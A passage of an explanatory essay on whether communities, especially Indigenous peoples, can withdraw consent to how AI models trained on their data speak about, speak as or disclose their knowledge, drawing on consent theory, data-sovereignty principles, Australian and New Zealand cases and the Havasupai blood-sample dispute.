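# Can communities withdraw consent from how AI models trained on their data behave toward them?

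## What a community asks for when it withdraws consent

Developers train AI models on text, pictures and recordings that other people made, usually for some other purpose. Much of this material comes from communities such as Indigenous peoples, artists' groups, disabled people and the members of online forums. Indigenous peoples have claimed authority over data about themselves since at least the 1990s, but they developed that claim with health surveys, research projects and archives in mind. Unlike an archive, a trained model can answer a stranger's questions about a community, write in the community's language, retell its stories and imitate its members. It is an open question whether a community can also withdraw consent to this behavior, and what would have to change if it did.

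Here, a *community* is any group with shared data or a shared identity. *Model conduct* means a deployed AI system speaking about a community, speaking as it, disclosing its knowledge, working in its language or judging its members. A *withdrawal* is the community's declaration that a permission has ended or never existed, together with a request for changes. The second case matters because in many cases nobody asked for permission. In *EMRIP19* (2026), a statement to a United Nations expert body, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus said that outsiders were already scraping and compiling its peoples' languages, oral histories and faces without those peoples' knowledge or consent.

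### How developers build an assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In the second stage, pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next *token* (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. When the prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. After weeks or months, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The third stage, fine-tuning, trains the model further on chosen examples or rewards it for outputs that people prefer.

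At the fourth stage, developers turn the *model* into a *system*, as OpenAI did when it built ChatGPT on models such as GPT-5. They add a chat interface, standing instructions that accompany every conversation, filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and often web access. They then deploy the system and update it, usually by fine-tuning the model further or connecting it to new sources of facts, because repeating pre-training costs so much. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

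Developers could seek consent at the first stage, but mostly they do not. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes the popular pre-training collections as largely publicly available data, and reports a survey on whether companies should be free to train on such data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Ninety per cent of the public respondents were against and 4 per cent in favour, compared with 64 per cent and 31 per cent of practitioners. Those figures concern copyright holders, and a community often holds no copyright in what it regards as its own. For example, the copyright in recordings of its elders may belong to the visiting linguist who made them.

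### The archive example

In an invented case, a language community of 20,000 people keeps an online archive. A company copied the archive's 15 million tokens into a training set of 15 trillion tokens and trained a general assistant on it. The set also contains 60 million tokens that outsiders wrote about the community. The community now wants its archive removed, and it wants the assistant to stop imitating its elders and stop retelling restricted stories, which its custom allows only some people to tell or hear. A member who lives abroad wants the assistant to teach her the language. A student with no connection to the community wants to learn its history.

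The archive accounts for one in every million tokens in the training set, and the community's own words make up a fifth of what the set contains about the community.

A model doesn't store each story in a separate row that an administrator could find and delete, as a database would. Every text in the training set slightly changes the same weights. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about particular texts a model can hold. They count a text as memorised to the extent that having the model lets someone compress it into fewer bits than general knowledge of the language would allow. They first trained models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn, so anything retained must be memorised. The amount retained levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. When they used real text, models memorised up to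 their capacity, and past that point memorisation of individual texts fell as the models learned reusable patterns instead. The largest of these models had 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than a leading assistant, but other estimates are similar. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

If the assistant has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, like a real model that Morris and colleagues cite, its weights can hold 28.8 billion bits at 3.6 bits each. Divided evenly over the training set, that is about 0.002 bits per token, so the archive's share is about 29,000 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes. That is about a page of plain text, from an archive that would fill many shelves. A model a hundred times larger would have room for only a few hundred kilobytes of the archive.

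The even split is unrealistic. The model may reproduce word for word a story that dozens of websites have copied, while retaining nothing specific from a page that appears once. More important for the community, most of what the archive contributed is probably general patterns, such as how the language builds its verbs or how an elder opens a story, rather than memorised text. Morris and colleagues would count these patterns as generalisation, and an imitation of an elder draws on them. They are also mixed with whatever the model learned from the outsiders' 60 million tokens.

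### Consent, one person's and a group's

Philosophers use "consent" to mean a person's power to permit an act that would otherwise wrong them. *Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) lists the standard disputes about it: how informed, free and competent the person must be, whether consent takes a state of mind or some outward act, and which actions a given consent covers. People can normally withdraw consent they have given. In *Fickle consent* (Dougherty, 2013), Bethany told a neighbour last week that they could cut across her lawn today, but yesterday she took it back. Her present dissent overrides her past consent, so the neighbour may not cross, even though she changed her mind because of a mistaken belief about a stolen garden gnome. By contrast, someone who has promised to help with a house move cannot cancel the promise by saying they have changed their mind.

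Dougherty attaches conditions to the general rule. The dissent must come from someone in a fit state of mind, a binding contract can fix a permission for a term, and a weightier consideration (the neighbour is fleeing a mob) can override the owner's refusal. He explains the rule by saying that people do best under it, because it keeps their options open and reduces mistakes about whether they consent. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, argues that consent to what others do to one's body is always revocable, but does not extend this to property. A gift is plausibly a permission that the giver cannot take back. A community that put its stories online may have done something like opening a path across a lawn or giving a gift, and it can change its mind much more easily in the first case.

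Bethany's dissent stops only future crossings. Similarly, the company has already finished its pre-training run, but each answer the assistant gives is a new act, so a withdrawal of consent applies more easily to the assistant's conduct than to its training.

All of these cases involve one person and one permission. *Collective consent* is permission that a group gives or refuses through its own procedure, rather than the sum of its members' individual permissions. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues for it by pointing to the failures of "notice and consent", the familiar pop-up with a button. The click covers the collection of data but handles later reuse badly, including training a generative model on old data. One person also cannot consent for everyone the data reveals. If an elder's recorded life story names her cousins and describes a ceremony, her consent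 alone leaves out many people with a stake in it. Kyi and colleagues propose that assemblies of randomly chosen members hear evidence and decide for the rest, but they have not yet tried this. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus also rejects the clicked box, but it looks to customary law and existing Indigenous governance for the decision, not to randomly chosen members. Companies tend to read the legal standard of free, prior and informed consent as a single agreement at the start, and both proposals go beyond that.

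### Data sovereignty, OCAP and CARE

*Data sovereignty* is the claim of a people or community to govern the collection, storage, use and interpretation of data about it. According to *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026), for Indigenous peoples this means that data should be subject to the laws of the people they relate to, regardless of which country the server is in. The claim covers data *about* a people as well as data *from* it. In the archive example, it would therefore extend to the outsiders' 60 million tokens, a demand that is much easier to dispute than control of the archive.

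Two sets of principles dominate the practice. The older, OCAP, dates from a 1998 meeting of the committee behind a First Nations and Inuit health survey in Canada. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* defines *ownership* as a community owning its information collectively, in the way a person owns personal information. *Control* covers every stage of research and information management that affects the community. *Access* is the right to obtain data about oneself, wherever it is held, and to decide who else can obtain it. *Possession* is physical custody of the data, which lets a community enforce its ownership. The Centre trademarked the name after finding that researchers were distorting it, and it insists that the principles belong to First Nations and not to Indigenous peoples in general.

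CARE is the international counterpart. Its drafters met in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018, according to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, and wrote it to complement FAIR, a set of open-science principles under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR concerns the condition of the data, and CARE the people behind them. In the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) the letters stand for the following:

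- *Collective benefit*: Indigenous peoples should gain from the systems that use their data.
- *Authority to control*: institutions must recognise their rights in the data, including collective and individual consent to collection and use.
- *Responsibility*: whoever works with the data must show openly how the work supports self-determination.
- *Ethics*: Indigenous rights and wellbeing come first throughout the life of the data, future uses included.

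In *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), the Alliance added that CARE also applies to data already collected, and that a community's own rules take priority where it has them.

Both sets of principles were written for data and only partly fit a trained model. Possession, for example, makes sense for files. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that the technologist Amber Craig and others at Papawai Marae in New Zealand are working out how to bring home data that others took and host it on their own land. But a company can return every file and still keep the weights it trained on them. CARE comes closest to model conduct in its second principle, under which Indigenous governing bodies determine how their peoples "are represented and identified within data". That principle would have to be extended to cover what a chatbot tells a student,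 and some people are working on this kind of extension. Brown and colleagues point to a Māori framework that adapts the data principles for algorithms, and an article in the United Nations' *UN Chronicle* (2026) calls for consent throughout the design, deployment, evaluation and revision of AI systems.

### Three kinds of community

Who withdraws consent matters a great deal. Some communities are self-governing peoples, and a company refused by such a people's government at least knows who is refusing. The Cherokee Nation, for example, has over 450,000 citizens and a government that convened a task force on AI and data sovereignty in late 2024. According to *AI Reflections*, a guide from the University of British Columbia, the task force recommended governance committees and a questionnaire for any AI company that wants to work with the Nation.

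Others are organised associations. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, asked speakers of te reo Māori to record words and phrases, and used the recordings to build speech tools in its Papa Reo project. It acts as guardian of the recordings and the models derived from them, and grants access only for purposes consistent with Māori customs and values. It can make decisions about that collection, but it does not govern the Māori.

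A diffuse social group has no governing body. Disabled people, for example, share experiences, a politics and the slogan "Nothing about us without us", but no council can withdraw consent on behalf of them all. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) borrow the word "sovereignty" from OCAP and CARE for their work on assistive technology. They use it to mean the disabled *individual's* authority to decide when to rely on others and on what terms. That authority may be the most such a group can claim without first building an institution.

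### Four requests

People who say "we withdraw our consent" may be asking for any of four things.

1. **Stop using our data.** This concerns future collection, future training and live use, as when an assistant with web access reads the archive in order to answer a question. A developer can comply in full and leave the existing model exactly as it is.
2. **Take it out of the model.** This concerns weights that already exist. In the strict sense, *removal*, it means making the model match one that never trained on the archive.
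3. **Make the model behave differently toward us.** This concerns conduct. Instructions, filters or fine-tuning may be enough, and where they only block an output (*suppression*) the knowledge behind it can remain. The request can also be for more, such as fewer mistakes in the language.
4. **Let us govern the model.** This is a demand for standing authority over decisions to come. A community might use it to keep its data in.

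*Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026), written with the First Peoples' Cultural Council of British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project, describes how Meta built text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages in Canada. Meta used scraped recordings, apparently against the terms of the organisation that published them, and released the models without the speakers' knowledge or permission. If Meta now promised never to use the recordings again, the models could still produce the voices, and retraining or filtering Meta's own copy would not change the copies other people have downloaded. Pine and the two organisations say that community collaborators should own data and models entirely, and that consent should be "continued", which means that developers must seek it again before they deploy or distribute anything. In BetaKit's *How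 Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, Tsosie, who argues for sovereignty over health data, assumes that the data are already on their way into such systems and asks whether the community "governs what it becomes".

In the archive example, "the archive out" combines the first two requests. The demand about restricted stories belongs mainly to the third, which concerns conduct, because outsiders may have published their own versions, and a model never trained on the archive could still retell those. The demand about elders is also about conduct. Pine's account records the same worry in real communities, especially about the voices of people who have died. The community has not yet asked to govern anything, although someone will have to decide next year whether a newly recorded story is restricted.

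Full removal of the archive could leave the member abroad without her language lessons. She needs an assistant that is good at the language, and the archive may be the best text in that language it ever trained on. The student would still get a history of the community, but it would come entirely from the 60 million tokens that outsiders wrote.

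## Deciding what the claim rests on

Even if the company in the archive example should never have copied the archive, that doesn't by itself oblige it to change what its assistant says about the community, because copying a text and describing the people who wrote it are different acts. Similarly, a novelist who can stop a publisher from pirating her book can't stop a reviewer from calling it dull. A community that claims authority over how a model behaves therefore needs a further argument, and it has at least five to choose from. Some start from the data, while others would apply even if the developer had never seen any of it.

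Three test cases help to tell them apart.

- *Silent use.* The company trains a model on the archive and sells it only for summarising shipping contracts. The model never mentions the community, writes in its language or retells its stories.
- *Insult without data.* A rival company trains an assistant on nothing from the archive. The assistant tells users that the community's ceremonies are an excuse for drinking.
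- *Clean retraining.* The first company retrains its assistant from scratch without the archive. The new assistant still imitates elders, having picked up the manner from outsiders' transcripts, and it gets more of the community's history wrong than the old one did.

### Limited permission

The most familiar argument is that the company went beyond what the community had agreed to.

1. It is wrong to use the archive in certain ways without the community's permission.
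2. Any permission the community gave covers some uses and not others.
3. It does not cover training a general assistant, or having that assistant speak as an elder.
4. So the company wrongs the community when it does these things.

If the community put the archive online itself, the third premise needs the most defence. Philosophers call the range of actions that a consent permits its *scope*. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, separates the question of scope from the question of what consent is. Someone who lets a friend stay in her summer house has clearly consented to something, but exactly what she has consented to is a further question.

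The scope of consent might depend on what the giver had in mind, what the giver communicated, or what the evidence supports. Dougherty (2021) argues in *The Scope of Consent* that consent is behaviour that expresses the giver's will about how someone else acts, and that its scope depends on certain evidence about how to interpret that behaviour.

Suppose the archive went online in 2009 with a notice welcoming families, learners and students. The elders had never heard of language models, so they neither intended to permit training one nor said that anyone could. If evidence of what the community wanted decides the matter, the company has to ask what it can reasonably conclude from the notice, the archive's purpose and the warnings printed beside restricted stories. The notice surely lets a student quote a story in an essay, but reading it as permission for a company to build a machine that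 talks like the elders is a stretch. The company would have a much better case if the community had attached an open licence allowing any reuse, because the licence would be the best evidence of what the community wanted.

Some communities already require different permission for different uses of the same work. In *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998), the Federal Court of Australia heard evidence about a painting by John Bulun Bulun, a senior member of the Ganalbingu people of Arnhem Land. He had painted it in 1978 with the permission of senior Ganalbingu people, and later let an art book reproduce it. A textile company then imported about 7,600 metres of fabric that copied much of the design. According to Bulun Bulun's evidence, he probably wouldn't have needed to consult the other traditional owners about an art book, but all of them had to agree to mass production.

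Generative AI makes such lines harder to draw in advance. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, call this the *scope problem*. A voice actor who records for an audiobook tool can't evaluate everything the model might later generate in their voice, including hate speech or financial advice. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a "consent gap" in which people can agree to the first use of their data but can't meaningfully agree to the countless outputs it may enable. They are writing about individuals, but a council of elders can't foresee the outputs either.

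Taken strictly, this argument rules out too much, because failing to foresee a use does not by itself put that use outside the scope of consent. Anyone who publishes a book lets readers draw on it in ways the author never foresaw, and the readers do no wrong. The voice actor example works because the actor agreed to a stated purpose and hate speech is plainly outside it.

It is a poor defence for a company that never asked for consent to argue that nobody can withdraw consent they never gave, because the company would be admitting that it acted without permission. The argument is right about the word "withdraw", which is why a withdrawal can also consist of declaring that no permission ever existed.

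The company can still dispute the first premise. Nobody needs permission to read a public web page and learn from it, and the company will say that training is a kind of reading. Pistilli and Trevelin mention Catherine Flick's proposal, following Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, to think of consent as waiving expectations that otherwise hold. On that view, the community has to show that there was already an expectation against this use. That is fairly easy for restricted stories, although the company may deny that the community's custom binds outsiders. It would be harder for a recipe or a weather diary.

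A good result doesn't make up for a lack of permission. Sun imagines a patient who refuses cosmetic work during surgery on his broken nose, but wakes up delighted that the surgeon did it anyway. The surgeon still wronged him. The member abroad loves her language lessons, but by the same reasoning the company can't treat her gratitude as consent. However, Sun is writing about serious wrongs to people's bodies, and copying a text is usually less serious.

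**Consent that others have relied on.** If the community did give permission, the company may say it is too late to withdraw it, because the company has spent millions relying on it. Dougherty's rule in favour of present dissent protects the person who gave permission. But the person who received it also has interests, and these grow once he has acted on the permission, for example by building a house on the land.

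Sun's case for revocability rests partly on the limits of what people can know when they consent. Someone who tries on a dress may learn everything about it and still be unable to commit to wearing it unaltered in a year, because she doesn't know how she will have changed. Her consent would be valid until she revoked it. A community that opened its archive before anyone could cheaply clone a voice was in a similar position. If the analogy holds, the company did nothing wrong by training on the archive while the permission stood, but it can't rely on that permission for every future imitation.

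Sun also wants a lower standard for withdrawing consent than for giving it. Ignoring a real refusal wrongs someone, whereas not acting on real permission usually doesn't. This is less clear for an assistant than for a surgeon, because the member abroad loses her lessons if the company holds off too readily.

Pistilli and Trevelin add a practical obstacle, the *temporality problem*. A person can give consent in a moment but can't remove their data from a trained model as easily. Meanwhile, the model's outputs spread and become training data for later models, which weakens the link between the original permission and the current use. This may excuse the company from undoing what it can't undo, but not from stopping new outputs where an instruction or a filter would be enough. The company's reliance on the old permission mainly affects who should pay for the change and how quickly it must happen.

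None of this helps against the rival's insult, because the rival used nothing that belonged to the community.

### Integrity

In many countries, an author who has sold the copyright in a work can still object if the new owner mutilates it or displays it in a degrading way. Lawyers call this the *moral right of integrity*. A community could base its claim on an adapted version of this right.

1. Makers keep a bond with a work after they publish or sell it, and derogatory treatment of the work injures them through that bond.
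2. A community can have such a bond with its stories, designs and ceremonies, whichever member made a particular version.
3. A model can treat these things in a derogatory way, for instance by turning a creation story into an obscene joke.
4. So the community may object when a model does this.

Bulun Bulun's evidence illustrates the second premise. His painting showed a waterhole from which, in Ganalbingu belief, his people and their creator ancestor emerged. He told the court that the ancestor had handed down the designs together with the land, and that he had a duty as well as a right to paint them. Interfering with the painting was therefore "tantamount to interference with the land itself".

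The judge admitted this evidence but could not base communal copyright on it. Under the Australian statute, the author of an artistic work owns the copyright, and supplying an idea to the artist does not make someone a joint author. The textile company had already admitted infringing Bulun Bulun's own copyright and accepted a permanent injunction. The court dismissed the remaining claim, brought by George Milpurrurru, the most senior Ganalbingu man, that the Ganalbingu people as a whole had an interest in the copyright.

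The judge did find that Bulun Bulun owed his people a duty not to exploit the painting in ways that went against their customs, and to take reasonable action against anyone who infringed the copyright. So the law protected the community only through the artist, which is of little use where a visiting linguist holds the copyright in the recordings.

In 2003 the Australian government circulated a draft bill on Indigenous communal moral rights. It would have let a community object in its own name to derogatory treatment of a work that drew on its traditions. But the community would have needed an agreement with the artist, and the bill never became law.

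The most detailed proposal is in *Ko Aotearoa Tēnei* (2011), the Waitangi Tribunal's report on Wai 262, a claim that six Māori lodged in 1991. The Tribunal is New Zealand's permanent commission of inquiry into breaches of the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown. Its report covers *mātauranga Māori* (Māori knowledge) and two classes of work. *Taonga works* are treasured works with an ancestry, a story and guardians (*kaitiaki*). *Taonga-derived works* have only a general Māori element, such as the stylised spiral in Air New Zealand's logo.

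The Tribunal recommended different rules for different uses:

| Use | Who could object | What the objection could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory or offensive public use | Anyone | Taonga works, taonga-derived works and mātauranga Māori |
| Other commercial use | Kaitiaki only | Taonga works and mātauranga Māori |

An expert commission would decide disputes, and the courts could enforce its decisions. The commission would weigh the guardians' interests against those of intellectual property owners and the wider public, and none would automatically take priority.

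*Protecting Taonga Works* (Anyon-Peters, 2018) gives a chief's facial tattoo on a toilet seat as an example of offensive use. The Tribunal would have stopped such uses even where they had already begun, but left other existing uses alone because it did not think "confiscating those rights" could be justified. The same approach would suit a company that has built on an old permission. Its past investment would protect it from demands to stop inoffensive uses, but not degrading ones.

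Anyon-Peters thinks the proposal gives guardians too little. The Tribunal did not define "derogatory". If its commission borrowed the test from trade mark law, a use would have to be likely to cause outrage, so one that only broke Māori custom would not count as derogatory. It is also unclear who has to take offence, especially where a work has no guardians. The proposal gave guardians ways to block misuse, but no positive legal rights. By 2018 the government had implemented none of the recommendations on taonga works. *Protecting taonga works and mātauranga Māori* (2019), from New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, still listed a new legal framework as a question for future work.

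The proposal is useful for AI because it covers the use of a work or of knowledge, regardless of which copy the user learned it from. A community can object to an assistant that garbles a sacred story, whether the assistant learned the story from the archive or from a missionary's memoir. The objection therefore still applies if the model is retrained without the archive. But the model must have mistreated some work or body of knowledge. The rival's remark about drinking might qualify because it degrades the ceremonies, but a plain slur on the community's members would not.

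### Unwilling contribution

People often feel worse about an attack when someone has used their own words to make it.

1. It is wrong to make people contribute, against their will, to something that works against them.
2. A developer that trains on a community's words makes the community contribute to what the model does.
3. Some of what the model does works against the community.
4. So the community has a special complaint about that conduct, on top of any complaint that other people might have.

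Pistilli and Trevelin describe a similar problem, which they call the *autonomy trap*. People who agree to share their data may help build a system that later narrows their options or produces a synthetic version of them that acts against their values. They report that professional voice actors have discovered synthetic copies of their voices in political messages. In the archive example, recordings of the elders might help train an accent detector that a government then uses to cast doubt on their relatives' asylum claims.

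The first premise is too broad. Historians use a church's own letters to expose what it concealed, and journalists quote politicians against themselves. The church and the politicians unwillingly contribute to something that works against them, but nobody has wronged them. Deception may be what distinguishes the bad cases. A historian's readers can see whose letters they are and judge whether they support the conclusion. If an assistant uses idioms from the archive to write a message in which "an elder" endorses a new mine, the message persuades people only because they believe the voice is real. This makes the argument much stronger against imitation than against criticism.

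It also matters how much the archive contributed. The archive is such a tiny part of the training set that the contract-summarising model would almost certainly work just as well without it. But it may be nearly all of the text in the language, so a convincing imitation of an elder could depend on it heavily. It is hard to press a complaint about having helped when the help made no difference, although someone might argue that the amount is irrelevant, since people object to even a tiny part of their taxes paying for a war.

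The complaint about data use no longer applies once the company has retrained without the archive, however badly the new assistant behaves. Members who read its mistakes would be unlikely to feel that the company had put things right, but their objection at that point can't be to the use of their data.

### Self-determination

A community can also leave the data aside and object to the power that an assistant has over it.

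1. People who are subject to a power over important parts of their common life should have a say in its use.
2. A widely used assistant has this kind of power over a small community.
3. So the community should have a say in how the developer makes the assistant behave toward it.

The second premise is quite plausible for a community of 20,000. Teachers, officials and the community's own children may ask an assistant more questions about the community than they ever ask a knowledgeable member. Anyon-Peters cites Johnson Whitehira on a similar imbalance. When Māori take up photography, they have no effect on the much larger culture it came from, but outsiders who use Māori things in uninformed ways can dilute Māori culture.

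Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, explains why individual consent is badly suited to controlling this power. Viljoen argues that large technology companies mainly want insights about populations of people who share some feature, rather than about one particular person. In *Socializing Data Value*, Viljoen (2021) says that the point of data production is "to put people into population-based relations with one another". Reforms that give individuals more control over their data, or more money for it, do not address these relations.

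If one member of the community records herself, the company can learn from her recordings what the community's accent sounds like. Its system can then pick out her cousin by his accent, even though he never recorded anything. He is affected by the permission she gave, but he can't withdraw permission because he never gave any.

Viljoen's remedy is democratic governance of data. This helps communities because it treats decisions about data as collective, but it does not give any one community a veto. The same data also affect the student, the assistant's other users and a neighbouring people with a similar accent, who would all have some claim to a say.

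A self-governing people may be able to appeal to something more specific. The Māori text of the 1840 treaty guarantees *tino rangatiratanga*, or full authority, over all treasured things. But the Waitangi Tribunal (2011) said that full authority would not always be possible in modern New Zealand. Anyon-Peters objects that balancing Māori interests against other people's already reduces that authority. In her view the interests are also unequal, because misuse can do spiritual and cultural damage to Māori, while the public's interest is largely commercial.

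The self-determination argument is too broad, because almost any group could use it. A church, a political party and a state all have shared records and a shared identity, and an assistant can influence how millions of people see them. If that entitled them to decide what the assistant says, a ruling party could withdraw its consent to answers about its prison camps, and a church could do the same for answers about abuse by its priests. Nobody owns what others say about them, and critics depend on that freedom. In New Zealand's copyright review, MBIE recorded comments about the conflict between offensive use and freedom of expression, including a suggestion to respond to derogatory treatment with education.

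It is better to limit the kinds of conduct that the power covers than to reserve the power for communities that are small or oppressed. Reserving it for them would exclude states and large churches, but a small people's government can also mistreat someone, and its critics need protection as much as anyone else's do.

*Speaking about* a community means making claims about it. Other people can check these claims, and they have an interest in hearing even those the community dislikes. A community can reasonably ask for accuracy, corrections, or the inclusion of its own account alongside others, but it should not be able to stop a model from discussing it at all.

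*Speaking as* a community means producing words that appear to come from the community or one of its members. A veto is much easier to defend here, because the words carry the authority of people who never said them and mislead the listener. A church that prevents an assistant from writing fake sermons in its bishop's name does not silence critics, who can make the same points in their own voices. Obvious parody deserves an exception because it deceives nobody.

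*Disclosing* means passing on knowledge that a community keeps to certain people. A community has a strong case for secrecy about a ceremony that concerns only its participants, but a weak one about what its leaders did to other people. Protecting secret knowledge can also require disclosing some of it. The Tribunal proposed a public register of guardians, but Anyon-Peters points out that guardians are unlikely to register sacred knowledge, because disclosing it would breach Māori custom. Similarly, a community that wants an assistant to withhold a story has to tell the company enough to recognise the story.

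An assistant's use of the community's language is harder to classify. The elders may reasonably object if an assistant presents its own invented grammar as correct. But the language also belongs to the member abroad, and a general veto over its use would cut her off from it.

### Harm and discrimination

The last argument is the simplest, and it needs neither data nor permission.

1. A developer must not wrongfully harm people, or treat them worse because of the group they belong to.
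2. Some model conduct does this, as when a hiring system marks down applicants from the community.
3. So the developer must stop it, whether or not anyone has asked.

A single disabled applicant can complain about such a hiring system without belonging to an organised community. Discrimination and defamation law already enforce parts of this duty. It is odd to call such a complaint "withdrawing consent", because consent would not have made the conduct acceptable. For example, it would be unfair for an assistant to steer landlords away from a community's members even if the community's leaders had agreed to it.

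However, some conduct is deeply unwelcome to a community without being harmful by outsiders' standards. Suppose the assistant retells a restricted story, accurately and respectfully, to a stranger on another continent. The company will see no victim. Yet Bulun Bulun told the court that unauthorised reproduction of his painting threatened the whole system on which the stability of his society rests. If outsiders decide what counts as harm, they will probably leave out what matters most to the community, but if the community decides, the argument from harm becomes an argument from self-determination.

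An earlier Australian case, *Milpurrurru v Indofurn* (1994), suggests a compromise. When the court assessed the damage to the artists, it considered the effects of unauthorised copying under Aboriginal customary law. A court can do this without sharing the beliefs behind the custom, as long as it accepts that the custom has real consequences for the people who live under it.

Concern about harm can also be a reason to leave data in a model. After the clean retraining, the assistant makes more mistakes about the community's history because its training data no longer includes the community's own account. A community that cares mainly about such mistakes might do better to insist on corrections and let the company keep the archive.

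### What the data adds

Here is how each argument fares in the three test cases.

| Argument | Silent use | Insult without data | Clean retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permission | Complaint, if the use went beyond the permission | No complaint | No complaint about new conduct |
| Integrity | Usually no complaint | Complaint only if the output degrades a work, ceremony or body of knowledge | Complaint continues wherever the mistreatment does |
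| Unwilling contribution | Complaint only if the product works against the community | No complaint | No complaint about new conduct |
| Self-determination | Little or no complaint | Complaint, but no veto over criticism | Complaint continues |
| Harm and discrimination | No complaint, unless the product harms members | Complaint, if the insult does wrongful harm | Complaint continues, and grows if the conduct is worse |

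Only the arguments from limited permission and unwilling contribution depend on the data. The arguments that best support a community's claim to a say in how a model behaves toward it would apply to any developer, whether or not the developer trained on the community's data. Authority over data therefore does not automatically extend to a model's conduct, and a community that rests its whole case on its data risks losing that case if the company deletes the data and retrains the model without it.

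The data still affects what a particular company owes. Every developer should avoid degrading the community, but the company that copied the archive also took something from the community and profited from the result. It may also have less of an excuse. R & T Textiles pleaded that it had not known about Bulun Bulun's copyright, and it withdrew the fabric from sale as soon as he sued. A company that copied restricted stories along with the warnings printed beside them can't plead ignorance as easily.

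Giving the community a say over the assistant's conduct might also be a way to repair the original wrong. If the company used the archive without permission and can't fully remove it from the model, it can't give back what it took. The community lost control over its voices and stories, and some control over what the assistant does with them is a closer substitute than money. The company would still owe the community something after retraining the model without the archive, since it would already have used the archive for years. But this debt would only justify a say over conduct related to the archive, such as imitating the elders who speak in it.

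The community's demands in the archive example therefore differ in strength. Its objection to imitations of its elders is the strongest, because the assistant is speaking as them and probably learned to do so from their own recordings. It also has a good case for keeping restricted stories private, and could make much the same case to the rival company. The community can ask for the student's history lesson to be accurate and can offer its own account, but none of the five arguments entitles it to stop the lesson.

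## Establishing who may speak for the community

Suppose the company in the archive example receives an email signed "Council of Elders", a group it has never heard of. The sender asks the company to stop the assistant from imitating elders or sharing restricted stories, and to leave the archive out of the next model. The email could be genuine, or a prankster could have sent it. If the company ignores a genuine withdrawal, it continues to do what the community has refused, but obeying a false one may end the language lessons of the member abroad at the request of someone who had no right to make it.

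The company should ask how the community reached the decision, and let the community settle who makes it. If the company instead asked a member it trusts whether the email is real, it would be choosing the community's leaders, and it would probably choose people who like its product.

In their guidance on language revitalisation, Pine and two organisations want companies to explain how they verify that the Indigenous speakers they work with "have the mandate and authority" to share their community's information. A mandate means that the community appointed the speaker, and authority means that the appointment covers the subject. A teacher may have a mandate to teach the language but no authority over ceremonies. Because the guidance is about people who help a company, it implies that companies need to check a speaker's authority to give consent as carefully as the authority to refuse it.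 A company that copied an archive without asking anyone has little basis for demanding a community-wide vote before it honours a request to stop.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The leading case of a group objecting to a later use of its data involves blood taken from the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin recruited a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. The fullest account is in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), which took the facts in the light most favourable to the Havasupai, as the court had to at that stage. On that account, Martin told Markow that the Havasupai probably wouldn't want a wider study, though he did not rule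 it out. She almost immediately applied for a grant to study schizophrenia among them.

The Havasupai gave permission at two levels. In May 1990 the tribal council authorised research into a genetic link with diabetes, according to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*. Individual members then decided whether to give blood. One of them, Aral Putesoy Kaska, remembers reluctance and questions about trust. She gave blood after the council convinced her that scientists could find a way to keep her daughters from getting the disease, as Bommersbach recounts in *Havasupai blood samples*.

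More than 200 people gave blood samples between 1990 and 1992. The consent form's stated purpose was to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", which goes well beyond diabetes. Accounts differ on how the researchers used the form. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports that every donor signed it believing the blood was for diabetes research only. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* reports that the researchers sought no written consent from members and mentioned only diabetes.

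In 1991 Markow reported that the members' genes varied too little for her to conclude that genetics explained the disease. Researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the samples in at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers. Some of this work concerned schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migrations from Asia. The migration research conflicted with the Havasupai's belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009) quotes a member as saying that the researchers "challenged our identity and our origins with our own blood".

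A paper about the origins of the Havasupai concerns everyone in the tribe, including people who never gave blood, so individual consent could not have settled whether to write it. Drabiak-Syed (2016), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, argues that research practice should recognise harms to a group, its culture and its dignity as legitimate risks.

The Havasupai objection began with individuals. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a dissertation defence and asked how the student had obtained the donors' permission, but got no clear answer. A few days later Martin told the tribal council that the university might have mishandled the samples. In May the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation. Because the tribe had its own government and territory, the university could hardly doubt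 who was objecting.

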